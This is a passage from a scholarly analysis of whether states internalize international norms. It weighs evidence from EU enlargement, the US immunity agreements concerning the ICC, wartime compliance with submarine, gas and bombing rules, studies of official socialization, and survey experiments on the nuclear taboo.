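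An episode from the middle of that period shows that the choice of documents can change the conclusion. In August 2010 the French interior ministry ordered local officials to clear 300 illegal camps within three months, starting with Roma camps. French ministers meanwhile assured the European Commission that they were not targeting any ethnic group. When the order leaked in September, the ministry replaced it with one that covered illegal camps regardless of who lived in them. France's highest administrative court later annulled the original order. Anyone who read only the ministers' assurances, or only the second order, would have concluded that the government accepted the norm.

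We can learn more about a state's motives from evasion than from an ordinary breach, since even the navy that believed in the norm attacked when the price of fish rose far enough. A government that looks for a lawful way to do what the norm forbids acts as if it cares about the law's penalties but not much about the reason for the law. But a state's officials do not all think alike. Those who draft the workaround may be carrying out a policy they dislike, and the colleagues who insisted on staying within the law may have done so because they respect it.

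### When insincere words bind

General Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile tortured thousands of people, and in 1988 it ratified the Convention against Torture. Ten years later the British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain, Spain and Chile had all joined the convention. Ratifying it had therefore helped his accusers, whatever he had meant by it. Britain eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health, but Chilean courts had by then begun to accept cases against him.

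Pinochet's promise bound him because judges could apply it. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) makes the stronger claim that political rhetoric can bind governments even where no court can enforce it. His case is the European Union's decision to admit the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe.

Schimmelfennig accepts that self-interest explains what most existing members wanted at first. Germany had much to gain from trade and stability on its eastern border, and Britain hoped a larger Union would be looser. France, Spain, Greece and several others expected to gain less and had reason to fear for their farm payments, regional subsidies or influence. They could get most of the economic benefits through trade and association agreements, without giving poorer countries votes and a share of the budget. The supporters of enlargement could not credibly threaten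 to leave the Union over it. On a purely rationalist account, the bargaining should have stopped at association. In 1991 the French president, François Mitterrand, was still saying that membership might be decades away.

Yet in June 1993 all the members agreed that the associated countries could join once they met certain conditions. Negotiations with the first of them opened in 1998, and eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

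Schimmelfennig attributes this outcome to "rhetorical action", the strategic use of norm-based arguments. For decades the western European governments had presented their community as a union of all Europe's liberal democracies, kept incomplete only by the Iron Curtain. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 called on other European peoples who shared its ideals to join. After 1989 the new democracies quoted this language back at the members, and so did the European Commission and the governments that favoured enlargement for their own reasons. The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without admitting that they had never meant what they said, or that they now put subsidies ahead of the community's principles. They found it easier to agree in public and argue about the timing and the terms.

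Schimmelfennig calls the reluctant governments entrapped rather than persuaded. They had used the rhetoric when it required nothing of them, and they could not disown it once it required them to act against their interests. If they had been persuaded, they should have stopped resisting, but they continued to look for delays and concessions.

Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova offered a more conventional explanation in 2003, arguing that enlargement served the existing members' long-term interests at modest cost, and that the applicants accepted hard terms because they needed membership far more than the members needed them. Interests plainly shaped the terms of entry. In 2004 farmers in the new countries started with a quarter of the direct payments that farmers in the old ones received, and the old members could restrict workers from most of the new countries for up to seven years. But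 interests explain less well why governments that expected to lose from enlargement agreed to it in principle in 1993, when the costs looked larger and association was still available as an alternative to membership.

If Schimmelfennig is even partly right, it is a mistake to dismiss official rhetoric because it is insincere. But the reluctant governments acted to protect their standing with the other members, and Goldsmith and Posner's model could accommodate this. If a state would look unreliable for staying silent at the start, it should look even more clearly unreliable for contradicting its declaration later.

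Entrapment also works only if somebody holds the speaker to its earlier words and the speaker needs that audience's good opinion. Both conditions hold in the European Union, whose members meet constantly and depend on one another's goodwill across hundreds of decisions. A dictator who signed the torture convention to frighten his opponents needs other states' good opinion much less, at least until he seeks refuge abroad.

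### Which statements deserve more weight

A United Nations speech praising a popular rule is almost no evidence that a government believes in the rule, because a government that did not believe in it would give the same speech. The same is true of most legal justifications that a government publishes after it has acted, and of signing an agreement that brings aid or good publicity.

The French order of August 2010 shows why internal documents are usually better evidence than public statements. The ministry wrote it for the officials who had to carry it out, so it had to state what the government actually wanted. Legal advice given before a decision is also useful, especially if it was unwelcome and the government gave something up to follow it. Interviews with former officials are a weaker substitute. Critics had complained that Goldsmith and Posner were guessing at motives, so Michael Scharf,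 an American law professor, arranged meetings with the ten living former Legal Advisers of the US State Department to find out how much international law had influenced policy. The advisers had taken part in decisions or worked close to them, and could describe arguments that no published document records. But they had also spent years giving legal advice, so they had a reason to believe it mattered.

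Admissions against interest are among the most convincing public statements, because a government gains little by making one insincerely. On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his parliament that the invasion of neutral Belgium broke international law, and promised to right the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims. Germany's enemies quoted the admission throughout the war. According to the British ambassador, the chancellor complained in private that same evening that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper".

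The chancellor's private remark is compatible with his public admission, since he may have thought both that the treaty bound Germany and that it was a poor reason for Britain to fight. He also had a reason to be candid, because an apology might have made Germany look less ruthless. But a government that cared about the law only for appearances would more likely have invented a legal excuse. His admission is therefore fairly good evidence that he recognised an obligation, though German troops were already in Belgium when he made it.

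## Do states keep rules that have become costly?

How a government acts when a rule is hard to follow reveals more about its beliefs than years of easy compliance. Landlocked Switzerland has never torpedoed a merchant ship, but that isn't evidence of what Swiss officials think about the practice. When following a rule would lose a state money, allies or battles, a government that followed it for convenience has a reason to stop, but one that believes in it still has a reason to continue. Germany faced such a choice in 1914, and broke a treaty by invading Belgium because its leaders thought this was the quickest way to defeat France.

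The timing of the burden also matters. States consider the expected burdens before they join a treaty, so a state that carries a burden it foresaw may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Cases are most useful when the burden arises after states have made their promise, comes from outside, and can be measured. The American campaign against the International Criminal Court nearly meets these conditions.

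### The price of supporting the Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in July 2002. The Court can try citizens of a non-member country for crimes committed on a member's territory. Members must hand over suspects. The Bush administration feared politically motivated charges against American soldiers and officials, so it asked member and non-member governments around the world to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the Court without U.S. consent.

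Congress added a threat to withhold aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)* (2006), a law of August 2002 withheld military aid for equipment and training from many of the Court's members, starting in July 2003. A member could keep the aid by signing an immunity agreement with the United States. The law exempted NATO countries and certain other allies, and it allowed the president to waive the penalty. A second law, passed in late 2004, extended the threat to economic aid.

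In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley asked why some governments signed and others refused. She found that American power and the threat to military aid explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused spoke of the Court's moral value. Those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had made a commitment and had to keep it. Kelley concluded that states' preferences are partly normative, and that treaties both screen for states that would have complied anyway and constrain their members.

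By May 2007, 100 governments had reportedly signed the agreements and 54 had publicly refused, according to Cotton and Odongo's (2007) study of the response in Africa. About two thirds of the governments whose answers were known had therefore signed. Many of the 100 had never joined the Court, so they broke no promise to it by signing. The United States also argued that Article 98 of the Rome Statute allowed such agreements, so even a member could sign and claim that it had kept its commitments.

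Of the 47 countries south of the Sahara on Cotton and Odongo's list, 29 belonged to the Court. Of those, 22 signed and seven refused: Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania. Of the 18 that did not belong, 15 signed and none publicly refused. The aid penalties applied only to members, so every government that refused stood to lose aid by doing so, which fear of the penalty cannot explain. The pattern fits the idea that joining the Court gave governments a reason to refuse, but it also fits screening, because the governments that joined presumably liked the Court more to begin with.

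Kelley's finding about the rule of law helps a little here. If only a liking for the Court mattered, governments with strong legal systems would have no obvious reason to be the ones that talked about keeping their word. But the rule of law can restrain a government in two ways. Officials may have come to value keeping legal obligations for its own sake, or a president may expect a lawsuit or a revolt in parliament after signing an agreement that conflicts with a ratified treaty. Only the first is internalization, and a measure of how well courts and officials follow the law at home will reflect both.

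The reasons governments gave for refusing suggest that some may have believed in the norm. Human Rights Watch, in *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003), reported that they did not want to legitimize immunity or create one system of justice for Americans and another for everyone else, among other reasons. Human Rights Watch was campaigning against the agreements, so it had reason to emphasize principled refusals. Still, a government that only wanted to avoid trouble could have told Washington that its parliament needed more time. Appealing to equal justice was more likely to annoy the United States, so a government had less reason to do it insincerely, unless it expected approval from voters or other governments.

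After the European Union adopted guiding principles on the agreements, Romania, which had signed early and wanted to join the Union, said it wished to amend its agreement to fit them. Romania faced pressure from both sides, so its change of mind is weak evidence of what it thought of the Court. Cotton and Odongo proposed four explanations for why African states had refused to sign: loyalty to regional organisations, pressure from campaigners, a belief that signing would violate the Rome Statute, and resentment at an intrusion on sovereignty. Three of these do not require any attachment to the rule. Cotton and Odongo admitted that without explanations from the leaders involved they could "only speculate".

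The size of the sacrifice also varied. Kenya lost $13 million for training and equipping troops, a substantial sum for a country where al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassy in 1998. Mali lost $309,000 a year, an amount it might have given up for national pride alone. France and Germany, as members of NATO, could refuse without risking any military aid. The penalty hurt the United States too. By 2006 the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, was publicly worrying about "shooting ourselves in the foot", and in October Congress restored the training money. A government might have guessed in 2003 that the United States would relent, though it could hardly have been sure.

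Botswana, a member of the Court, signed. According to a press report that Kelley cites, its government denied this for days before admitting it. Officials who hide a concession expect somebody to disapprove of it, whether or not they do themselves.

Together, these findings are good evidence that a promise can keep some governments following a rule after the disadvantages of doing so have grown. They are weaker evidence that governments believe in the rule, because concern for reputation, domestic politics and European pressure could each explain many of the refusals to sign. These explanations fit Kenya least well, since it gave up a substantial amount of money while 37 of the 47 governments on Cotton and Odongo's list signed.

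### Law in wartime

The fear of losing a war is a stronger reason to break a rule than aid worth a few million dollars. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, deliberately killed fewer enemy civilians than countries that had not. They also found no effect among democracies that had joined, or in wars where both sides had joined. Excluding either the two world wars or military occupations did not change the result.

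Strategy explained the killing much better. Valentino and colleagues argued that armies kill civilians when they think it will make the enemy surrender sooner or damage the enemy's war economy. As expected, states killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, long wars, and wars for large aims such as conquest. *Restraint or Propellant?*, another study of the same period, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than fifty thousand noncombatants. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that democratic values restrain armies once a war turns desperate.

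These results count against the claim that signing the conventions made civilians safer. They are weaker evidence about norms, because governments that never ratified may also have believed that armies should spare civilians, and comparing them with members would then hide the effect of that belief. The treaties also lacked detail where it mattered most, since no widely accepted treaty before 1977 had detailed rules on bombing cities from the air. Because nearly every state eventually joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, recent wars offer few non-members for comparison.

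Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, looked at a wider range of rules and got a more encouraging result. He scored how well each side in twentieth-century wars between states kept the rules, scoring issues such as poison gas, prisoners and civilians separately. Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. When both enemies had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely.

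The two studies reach different conclusions about democracies partly because they measure different things. Valentino and colleagues counted deliberate civilian deaths, whereas Morrow graded compliance across several issues, and the rules on treatment of civilians were among those that states followed least. A democracy that bombed cities but kept the rules on gas and prisoners could therefore score well overall in Morrow's study and still have a high count of civilian deaths in Valentino's.

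Morrow explains his results without assuming that states believe in the norms. Each army spares the other's prisoners so that the other will spare its own, just as the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By ratifying a treaty, a government shows its enemy which limits it is prepared to accept, which helps both sides recognize a breach. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow says that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves, and that actors follow such rules because they think it is in their interest.

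Reciprocity is a weaker explanation for the difference between democracies and other states, since dictators' soldiers are also captured. Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. The signal may be believable because voters, courts or opposition politicians can punish a leader who breaks the treaty. But they may want to punish the leader because they think killing prisoners is wrong. In that case the leader complies out of self-interest because other people believe in the rule, and a study of governments' conduct will show only the leader's self-interest.

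In the Second World War, fewer than one in twenty British and American prisoners died in German captivity, compared with more than half of Soviet prisoners. The German government had therefore not internalized a general norm that an army must keep its prisoners alive. Germany, Britain and the United States had all ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and the Soviet Union had not. Reciprocity explains some of the difference, because Britain and the United States held many Germans whom they could have mistreated in return. But the Soviet Union took German prisoners too, and Nazi racial doctrine, which treated Slavs as inferior, probably explains more of the difference than either the treaty or the fear of reprisal.

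Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, finds that compliance was worse on issues where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. A soldier acting alone can shoot a man who is trying to surrender, but cannot launch a gas attack. So some breaches reflect a government's poor control of its army rather than its indifference to the rule, and some restraint reflects the difficulty of committing the violation. The book also finds that violations tended to come early in a war. This timing fits governments that had never meant to keep the rule, or that wanted to gain an advantage before the enemy could respond, better than it fits governments whose sincere commitment was slowly worn down by desperation. The killing of civilians may be different, because Valentino and colleagues found that longer wars were deadlier for civilians.

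### Submarines, gas and bombers

Comparisons across many wars must treat very different governments and rules as alike. *Which Norms Matter?* (Legro 1997) instead compares three norms during the Second World War. Before the war, governments had tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships, the use of chemical weapons, and the bombing of civilians. Legro judges each norm's robustness by how precise it was, how long it had lasted and survived challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. If international norms drove conduct, states should have followed the most robust norm most closely.

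| Practice | The rule in 1939 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A precise rule, accepted by all the major naval powers, that a submarine must get the crew to safety before sinking a ship | Germany began abandoning it within weeks, and the United States dropped it on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |
| Poison gas | A ban from 1925 that the United States and Japan had not ratified | The main enemies in Europe did not use gas against each other in battle |
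| Bombing of civilians | Draft rules from 1923 that no government had adopted as law | Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until the middle of 1940, then bombed them heavily |

The most robust norm, on submarine warfare, collapsed first, while the ban on gas, which was weaker on paper, lasted through the war. If robustness determined how long norms last, the submarine norm would have outlasted the gas ban.

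Legro found a better explanation in organizational culture, his term for each armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy had come out of the First World War convinced that submarines could win a war by sinking merchant ships, and it planned accordingly. British admirals saw submarines as support for the battle fleet and were slower to use them against merchant ships. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. Few generals on either side liked gas, which slowed an advance and did not fit the kind of war they wanted to fight. In each case, a service pressed to use a forbidden weapon if it saw that weapon as central to its way of fighting, and was otherwise content to obey the rule.

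This is strong evidence against the view that a clear and widely accepted rule will bind states in a crisis. But three rules in one war are a small sample, and states stood to gain far more from breaking some than others. Britain could not feed itself without imports, so sinking merchant ships gave Germany a real chance of victory, while gas offered no state a comparable advantage. A stronger norm can fail before a weaker one if states have much more to gain by breaking it.

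Fear of reprisal also fits much of Legro's evidence. The British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so Britain could not deter submarine attacks by threatening to retaliate in kind. Both sides could retaliate with gas, and neither used it. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although Italy and Ethiopia had both accepted the ban, and Japan used it in China, but neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate. If moral horror of gas had been the main restraint, it should have protected Ethiopians and Chinese as well as Europeans.

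Private records from London support the same conclusion. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany, and told them it was absurd to consider morality on the subject. The chiefs advised against it mainly because Germany would retaliate and the gain was doubtful. Churchill's attempt to rule out moral objections in advance suggests that he expected them. Those objections may have been sincere, but the argument that prevailed in the papers was about the consequences of using gas.

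Reputation had some effect too, especially while the United States was neutral. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people, some of them Americans. Hitler then forbade attacks on passenger ships. The German government denied responsibility, and the navy had the submarine's log falsified. The government evidently cared how Americans viewed violations of the rule, but only while American neutrality was worth protecting.

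Military habit is the hardest of these explanations for either camp to accommodate. A military service's conviction about the proper way to fight is itself a shared norm, and officers often follow it without calculating. British admirals who gave little thought to sinking merchant ships had internalized a professional norm of their own navy, which happened to agree with the international one. Legro's comparison is therefore evidence against international norms as the cause of restraint, but it does not support the rationalist view that governments weigh each choice afresh.

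### What a breach does and does not show

The submarine war doesn't prove that the rule never had any influence, since a government may break a rule it meant to keep. A breach shows that the government thought the gain from breaking the rule outweighed everything that held it back. This puts an upper limit on the strength of the norm, and when the expected gain was enormous, that limit is very high.

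Studying only the cases where governments had much to gain from breaking a norm can hide the norm's effect entirely. Suppose 100 governments accept a norm strong enough to outweigh any gain below 1, and another 100 have no such norm. In each group, the gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between 0 and 4. All 100 governments without the norm break the rule, but only 75 of those with it do, so the norm prevents a quarter of the breaches. If a researcher has data only on cases where the gain was above 1, because historians write about the dramatic cases, every government in the data breaks the rule and the norm appears to do nothing. Wars between states are dramatic cases almost by definition, and data on them leave out the disputes in which a norm helped to keep the peace or kept a weapon out of the plans altogether.

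Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals show that these states came to value the mines more than the ban, but the ban may still have mattered to them before.

When a government breaks a norm, its behavior can help show whether the norm was outweighed or never mattered to it, though none of this evidence is conclusive. If the norm did matter, we would expect the government to try other options first, break the rule only as far as it thinks necessary, and return to it when the danger passes. A rule can also survive as law after everyone has broken it, though this doesn't show that the people bound by it believed in it. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges treated the submarine rules as still in force and found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated them,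 but did not count this towards his sentence because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

If no breach could ever count against a norm, though, the claim that states had internalized it would be as untestable as the claim that states always do what they prefer. How much a breach counts should depend on how much the state stood to gain from it. Germany's submarine campaign offered a chance to defeat its most dangerous remaining enemy in the west, and giving up that chance would have required an extraordinary commitment to the rule. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia is much stronger evidence against belief. The Italians had aircraft, tanks and a far better-equipped army, and would very probably have won without gas. If they broke the rule only to finish the war somewhat sooner, their government cannot have valued it much.

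## Can belief in a norm be found in officials and citizens?

In Legro's account of the Second World War, the officers of one service could hold firm beliefs about how to fight without the rest of their government sharing them. A state's leaders, officials and voters can likewise disagree about a norm, and the state's laws may reflect only one group's views.

In 1981 the French parliament abolished the death penalty at the urging of President François Mitterrand and his justice minister, Robert Badinter, although polls found that about three in five French people wanted to keep it. In February 1986, a month before Mitterrand's party lost its majority, France ratified a European protocol banning executions in peacetime. A later government would have had to renounce the protocol before restoring the death penalty, whatever its ministers or voters believed.

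Belief in a norm affects a state's conduct only if the people who hold it can influence the decision. Suppose a president with no scruples about a treaty gains 1 from breaking it but loses 0.4 for every tenth of the voters who believe in it. If 20 percent of voters believe in the treaty, the president loses 0.8 and breaks it. If 30 percent do, the loss would be 1.2, so the president keeps it. A further rise to 60 percent does not change the decision. An interviewer would correctly find that the president acts only from calculation, even as a pollster correctly found that belief in the treaty was growing among voters.

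The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (1999), in *International Institutions and Socialization*, made a similar point about campaigns for human rights. Leaders who give in to campaigners usually treat the norm as a constraint without coming to share it. Even some campaigners may be using it as a convenient weapon. Checkel thought officials were more likely to change their beliefs if they were not yet sure what they wanted.

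### Asking officials what changed their minds

Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, looked for such officials in Germany and Ukraine. During the 1990s the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, encouraged governments to accept dual citizenship and protect national minorities. Checkel interviewed 85 people who had taken part in debates on these subjects, some of them twice. He asked those who had been in small meetings to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion as descriptions of what had happened there.

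He checked their answers against press reports, specialist publications and confidential Council documents, reasoning that an official who was only pretending to be persuaded would probably give different reasons elsewhere. He also asked whether the setting favoured persuasion. Psychological research led him to expect persuasion among newcomers with few fixed opinions who talked in private with respected members of a group they wanted to join and heard arguments instead of lectures.

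Checkel found little persuasion in Germany. The 1913 citizenship law was based on descent, and immigrants who wanted to become German generally had to give up their old nationality. Activists in Berlin collected more than a million signatures for dual citizenship, and the churches supported the change. But most of these people had already wanted reform and used the European norms to pressure politicians. When Checkel showed the leader of a Turkish immigrant organisation a draft of the Council's new treaty, the leader was thrilled to have "additional ammunition". Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in 1997, and Checkel saw signs of persuasion only among some younger politicians.

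A new German government relaxed the citizenship law in 1999, bringing it close to the Council's norms. Checkel doubts that the norms were the main reason, because a younger generation had come to power and liberal democracies tend to widen access to citizenship anyway. Germany's official position changed because voters had replaced its older leaders, few of whom had changed their minds.

In Ukraine, by contrast, few officials had any experience of citizenship policy, because the country had been independent only since 1991 and Moscow had made the important decisions in Soviet times. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, had been an academic lawyer. Boris Tarasyuk, a deputy foreign minister, led a commission that began work in June 1993, met repeatedly in private and took advice from the Council's staff. Most of the people Checkel interviewed about these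 contacts described them as persuasion or deliberation rather than diplomatic bargaining. Ukraine defined citizenship by residence and law instead of ethnicity, and gave minorities more rights than most former Soviet states did.

Checkel considered the alternative explanation that Ukraine had adopted European norms to gain protection from Russia. He replied that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukraine was still debating neutrality. It decided to seek closer ties with the West only after Leonid Kuchma became president in July 1994. Checkel also pointed out that Croatia, Hungary and Latvia had treated their minorities in different ways, so a country's interests do not determine a single policy.

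This answer is more careful than those in most studies of norms, but it has weaknesses. Tarasyuk's commission existed to deal with Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, so its members had a reason to adopt the Council's standards whether or not they found them convincing. The commission also cannot have inspired Ukraine's first liberal laws, because the inclusive citizenship law passed in October 1991 and the law on minorities in June 1992, before the commission existed. It may have influenced the 1996 constitution and later amendments.

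The check on Chaliy's sincerity is also weaker than it sounds. Checkel interviewed him in 1997, about three years after the events, and the articles in which Chaliy gave a similar account date from 1997 and 1998. An official who wanted to look like a good European could have kept to the same story for that long. The interview questions may have helped him do so. *Sanctions, Social Learning and Institutions* (Checkel 1999) reports that one was "What role does persuasion play?" Checkel also asked whether officials saw the norms as tools in political battles. This gave them a chance to admit to calculation, but most people would rather say that a good argument had convinced them.

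Even if Chaliy and his colleagues were sincere, their beliefs had limited effect on what the state did. By the late 1990s the Council was having trouble with Ukraine over the citizenship of Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, prisons and the death penalty. Checkel thinks the officials still held their new beliefs. In a centralised state with little public pressure, a few converts could change policy on paper, but nobody made them set up the offices and procedures needed to apply it.

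Alastair Iain Johnston asked similar questions about Chinese diplomats in *Social States* (2008), a study of China's part in arms control talks and Asian security forums between 1980 and 2000. He distinguished three ways that taking part might change what officials do: they may mimic others because they are new and unsure how to behave, conform to gain status or avoid criticism, or be persuaded. Only persuasion is internalization in Kelman's sense.

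When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. A ban would make it harder for China to catch up, and Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to explain the decision. He attributed it largely to China's concern for its image, since Chinese diplomats did not want to stand almost alone against a treaty that most of the developing world supported. China completed a last series of tests before it signed and then did not ratify the treaty, which also suggests concern for appearances more than a belief that testing was wrong.

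Johnston's best evidence of persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments have discussed security since 1994. He looked for officials whose arguments moved towards the forum's ideas after they began to attend, and whose conduct then changed in the same direction without material rewards or threats to explain it. The forum had little to offer or threaten, because it works by consensus and cannot punish anyone. Chinese officials at first suspected that other members would use it against China. By the late 1990s, the foreign ministry officials who handled it were arguing inside the government for more multilateral discussion, and for the idea that a country does not become safer by making its rivals feel insecure.

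These officials argued this way among themselves, which makes their arguments better evidence of belief than a speech would be. But they were a small group whose careers had become tied to the forum, so they had a reason to think it valuable. China could also use talk of common security to criticise American alliances in Asia as relics of the Cold War.

Neither Checkel nor Johnston could follow large numbers of officials, and some of those who seem to have been persuaded may have already held those opinions when they arrived. Liesbet Hooghe examined this possibility in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005). She studied the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, whose officials are supposed to serve the Union as a whole rather than their own countries. The Commission should be the international organisation most likely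 to change its staff's beliefs.

Hooghe used surveys of top European Commission officials from 1996 and 2002 to compare how working there and their earlier lives had influenced their views. If the Commission had persuaded them, their support for the Union's authority should have depended on their experience inside it, such as length of service. Support was fairly high, but it owed more to what officials had learned in their home countries, through work in national ministries, party loyalty, or experience of how their country divided power. The surveys did not follow the same people from their first day, so they could have missed some changes of mind. Still, the result suggests that officials' agreement with an organisation does not prove that the organisation produced it.

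Hooghe's finding is compatible with sincere belief. An official who grew up in a federal country may think that several levels of government should share power, and may have joined the Commission for that reason. Von Stein's hypothetical converts to the IMF's economic ideas also believed in the norm before they made the legal promise.

### Would Americans approve of a nuclear attack?

None of these studies could vary how much an official would gain by breaking the norm. A survey experiment can, by randomly assigning people different versions of a story. Several researchers have used this method to study the norm against using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald and others call this restraint a taboo, meaning that people regard nuclear use as unthinkable and not just unwise.

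In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a national sample of Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional missiles. When each had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. This rose to about 39 percent when the conventional missiles had only a 70 percent chance, and to just over half when they had a 45 percent chance. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. Most respondents who opposed the nuclear attack seemed to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

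About four in five people did not choose the nuclear attack when it had no military advantage, and nearly half still refused when it doubled the chance of success. For the third or so who made up the difference, nuclear use was not unthinkable, because a large enough advantage could outweigh their aversion. The refusals could have come from either a strong norm or a strong fear of setting a precedent.

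Sagan and Valentino posed a much grimmer choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They wanted to recreate the American dilemma of 1945, according to Stanford News (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon against an Iranian city. The ground war would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. YouGov presented the scenario to a representative sample of 620 Americans in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*.

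In a later talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent approved of the attack when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost as many did when it would kill two million. Fewer people preferred the attack themselves than approved of a president's decision to launch it. A little over half preferred it in the version with 100,000 deaths, and a little under half in the version with two million. The researchers divided the 620 people among several versions of the story, so the groups were too small to reveal a modest fall in support.

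In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the Iran story again with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. They were paid volunteers from an online panel, split about evenly between men and women and between Democrats and Republicans. In different versions, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Support for the bomb grew with the number of soldiers it would save, but even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, a significant number of people supported killing two million civilians.

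This is more evidence against a taboo, but it does not mean that people were carefully weighing the consequences. More people supported the bomb when it cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though it saved 8,000 soldiers in both versions. Someone carefully weighing the consequences would have treated the two benefits as equal. Slovic and colleagues also offered people both bombs at once, and found that this could make the smaller one look acceptable as a lesser evil. If the order and framing of the options can change people's answers this much, many of them probably had neither a firm norm nor a settled view of their interests.

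Slovic and colleagues found that people with punitive attitudes were more likely to support nuclear strikes. Earlier research had linked such support to approval of the death penalty and of harsh treatment of immigrants. Some respondents may therefore have been following their own norm that attackers deserve punishment, so their support for the bomb does not show that they lacked moral views about it.

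Critics have objected to both the scenarios and the questions in these surveys. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election that used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so respondents reacted to a live dispute between parties. *Breaking Bad*, subtitled *How Survey Experiments Prime Americans for War Crimes*, argues that a scenario may suggest the bomb is legitimate if the only alternative is a bloody ground war and military leaders present both as serious options. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment, they found that support fell if the survey raised questions of law and ethics.

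That finding may mean that people have internalized the norm and need only a moment to remember it, as Kelman's account allows, or that they were responding to a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. In a real crisis, lawyers and opponents of the attack would raise the same questions, while generals and an angry press might push for it, so neither version of the survey is obviously neutral.

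*Nuclear Shibboleths* grants that these surveys have produced an impressive body of evidence, but calls the research "theoretically problematic". One difficulty is that people may refuse to use nuclear weapons for different reasons. A small, accurate weapon that killed few civilians might be acceptable to someone who objects to mass killing, but not to someone who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves. A survey scenario in which the bomb always destroys a city cannot distinguish between these two objections.

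### What a quick answer can reveal

People may not know why they give the answers they do, or may not want to say. The Chicago thesis *Experimentally Testing Theories of Norm Internalization in IR* timed people's answers, which offers a way around this problem. People should respond faster to internalized norms than to disputed ones, because someone who has to work out whether an act is acceptable does not yet take the norm for granted. The thesis also tested whether people recognise the distinctions scholars draw between kinds of norm. The doubts it raised about internalization usefully challenge scholars who have taken the absence of debate as evidence that a norm is internalized.

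But speed is evidence of habit, and people can have a habit without a belief. A driver may brake at a red light at once without ever having thought about whether the rule is right, and so without necessarily having internalized it. A doctor who has internalized norms of honesty and kindness, and deeply believes in both, may still hesitate before giving a patient bad news. Slow answers therefore count against the claim that people take a norm for granted more than against the claim that they believe in it.

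### Promises and treaties as reasons

Experiments with experienced policymakers are rarer. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), recruited 95 Americans, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives, with an average of 22 years' relevant experience. Each read about a trade agreement and rated how likely they would be to join it, on a five-step scale in which each step covered 20 percentage points. Half, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish violations, and the rest read that the agreement had no formal way to punish anyone. All participants then learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of failing to comply, and answered again.

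The experienced officials and executives became less willing to join, by 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. Enforcement increased the drop by only about 3 points. If they had feared only formal punishment, the drop should have been much smaller for those with the unenforced treaty. They apparently dislike making promises their country may break, even when the treaty provides no penalty.

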